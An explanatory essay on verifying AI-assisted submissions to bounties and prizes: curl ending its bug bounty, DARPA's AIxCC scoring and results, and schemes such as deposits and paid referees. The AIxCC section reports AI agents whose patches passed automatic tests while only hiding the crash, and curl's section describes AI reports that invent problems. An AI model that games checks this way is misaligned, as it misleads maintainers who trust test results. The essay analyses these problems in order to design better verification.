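In a well-known case, this change led the project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, to stop paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He had also tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

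According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

#### What happened after the payments stopped

At first curl received fewer reports, though some worthless AI reports still arrived. Stenberg cautioned in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that the project had also changed its reporting platform. In March curl returned to its old platform, HackerOne. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that by April the worthless reports were no longer a problem, but reports of all kinds were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Developers confirmed about 15 or 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

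Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement in curl's reports, though ending the bounty may have discouraged some careless reporters. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Many other open-source projects told him that they had seen the same trend.

The better reports did not reduce the work. The project received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it used to get in two months, according to *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Later that month, Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) described how he was spending almost all his time on reports. A correct report can take much longer to deal with than an obviously wrong one, because he has to confirm the flaw, judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation.

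Stenberg asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers. In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest and catch up on other work. He wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that no new customers bought support contracts during the break, even though paying customers would still have received help.

Closing the inbox reduced the load, but a project that keeps it closed may miss an important report. In October, curl was preparing a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities. It had brought the release forward because of a report of a high-severity flaw, a rating it had given to only two other flaws since 2021.

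### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) offered large prizes and did not rely on volunteers to check the entries. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 to encourage people to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, so they knew many of the answers in advance.

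A system proved that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash. It could also submit a patch, a change to the code that repairs the flaw. Software checked that the patched program still worked and no longer crashed. It tested each team's patch with the organisers' crashing inputs for that flaw and those from every team, including its rivals.

#### The penalty for wrong submissions

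The rules AIxCC (2025) published before the final gave up to 2 points for a proven flaw and up to 6 for a successful patch. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Teams could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking a flaw, its patch and a related warning from the organisers, but a wrong link lost the points it would have earned.

The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each program by

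1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate.

| Accurate submissions | Points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 19% |

If a team has ten correct patches worth 6 points each, its first wrong patch lowers its score by less than 0.01 points, so even a patch that is unlikely to be right is worth submitting. If the team also has ten wrong patches, another wrong one lowers its score by about 0.8 points and another right one raises it by about 6.4, so a guess is worth submitting only if it has at least an 11 percent chance of being right. The rule therefore penalises occasional mistakes only lightly but discourages teams from submitting large numbers of guesses.

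#### Results

The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

| Team | Final score | Points lost to the accuracy penalty | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | $4 million |
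| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | $1.5 million |

The scores come from *SoK*, an analysis of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Without the penalty for wrong submissions, Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more. The scores reflect reliability as well as skill, because several systems crashed or stopped working partway through.

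Automatic tests can also pass bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the crashing inputs and asked them to repair the 63 flaws. One agent's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found that the patches for 20 of those flaws were wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected those for 26. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program display the wrong colours at the edges. The AI models cost about $340 to run, while the manual review took two person-weeks. A prize that relies on automatic tests should therefore still budget for people to inspect the winning entries.

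### Refundable deposits

AIxCC's penalty works only if a team has points to lose. In an open bounty, someone who opens a new account has none, so the organiser might ask for a deposit instead. Suppose entrants get the deposit back if they win and lose it otherwise. On average, an entrant gains

*p* × prize − cost of entry − (1 − *p*) × deposit

where *p* is the chance of winning. With a $10,000 prize, a 1 percent chance and a $1 cost of entry, someone who pays no deposit gains $99 on average. A person with 1,000 such answers would have a good reason to submit them all. A deposit of $100 reduces the average gain to zero, and anything higher makes entry a losing bet.

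| Chance of winning | Deposit above which entry stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 5% | $525 |
| 20% | About $2,500 |

A deposit slightly above $100 would therefore discourage guesses with a 1 percent chance of winning, while someone with a 20 percent chance would still gain about $1,900 on average. But this works only if people can judge their own chances. An amateur whose chatbot has told him that his proof is perfect may pay the deposit even if his chance of winning is very low.

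The forfeited money would not cover much of the checking either. If a reading takes ten hours at $100 an hour, a forfeited $100 deposit pays for a tenth of it. A $1,000 deposit would cover the whole reading, but it would discourage anyone with less than about a 9 percent chance of winning, which could include people with promising ideas.

#### Who would stay away

Deposits could exclude some people with good answers while admitting companies with many poor ones. A student may be unable to risk a single deposit, especially in a country where $100 is a week's pay, while a well-funded company can easily afford to lose a hundred.

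Deposits are particularly unsuitable for projects such as curl that no longer pay rewards. A volunteer who is 90 percent sure a flaw is real would lose $10 on average by depositing $100 to report it, on top of the time spent writing the report.

An organiser could waive the deposit for people who have submitted a valid answer before, or for newcomers whom a recognised researcher supports. It could also return the deposit for any honest mistake, but judges would then have to decide which mistakes were honest, and the deposit would deter fewer guesses. If they returned half the deposits on wrong answers, the break-even deposit in the first example would rise from $100 to $200.

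### Other ways to limit the load

One alternative is to limit how many unchecked claims each person can have open. A newcomer might be allowed one, and someone with several confirmed results ten. This costs honest entrants nothing, but people can get around the limit by opening more accounts, as curl's experience with bans shows, so it has to apply to a verified identity. Identity checks also exclude some people, such as security researchers who need to stay anonymous.

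Organisers can also require evidence that a machine can check, such as a Lean proof or an input that makes a program crash. This is often better than a deposit because the entrant's money pays for evidence instead of a fee. In Epoch AI's tests on Erdős problems, each successful attempt by GPT-6 Astra, including the formal proof, cost between $47 and about $1,400. Entrants who can't afford that would need help from the organiser. An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, and formal proofs don't help with claims about drugs or new materials.

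### Paying people to check

When claims need human judgement, the most direct solution is to pay referees. They should receive the same fee whether they accept or reject a claim, so they have no financial reason to favour either verdict. The organiser can ask two referees to read the same random sample of claims independently, which would show how often they disagree and discourage careless reading.

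A funder can also reward people who find errors in a published claim. Suppose a proof has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious error, and a reader who spends ten hours on it has a 50 percent chance of finding one if it exists. The reader then has a 10 percent chance of earning the reward. If the reader's time is worth $50 an hour, the reward must be at least $5,000 to make the effort worthwhile. If the proof has only a 2 percent chance of containing an error, the reward must be at least $50,000.

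Rewards for finding errors work best for doubtful claims that many people already rely on. For a claim that is probably right, a flat fee for checking makes more sense, because someone should also be paid for confirming it. An unclaimed error reward may mean that the proof is sound or that nobody checked it. Error reports can also become too numerous to review, so each should identify a specific step and explain why it fails, ideally with a counterexample.

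Whichever methods it chooses, a funder can plan its prize around the amount of checking it can afford. With $100,000, it might offer a $50,000 prize and spend the other $50,000 on referees, which at $100 an hour pays for 50 ten-hour readings. The funder should announce this limit in advance, then screen and rank entries to choose which get a full reading. The smaller prize may put some people off, but an organisation that wants recognition more than money, as OpenAI apparently did with Navier–Stokes, would probably still enter.
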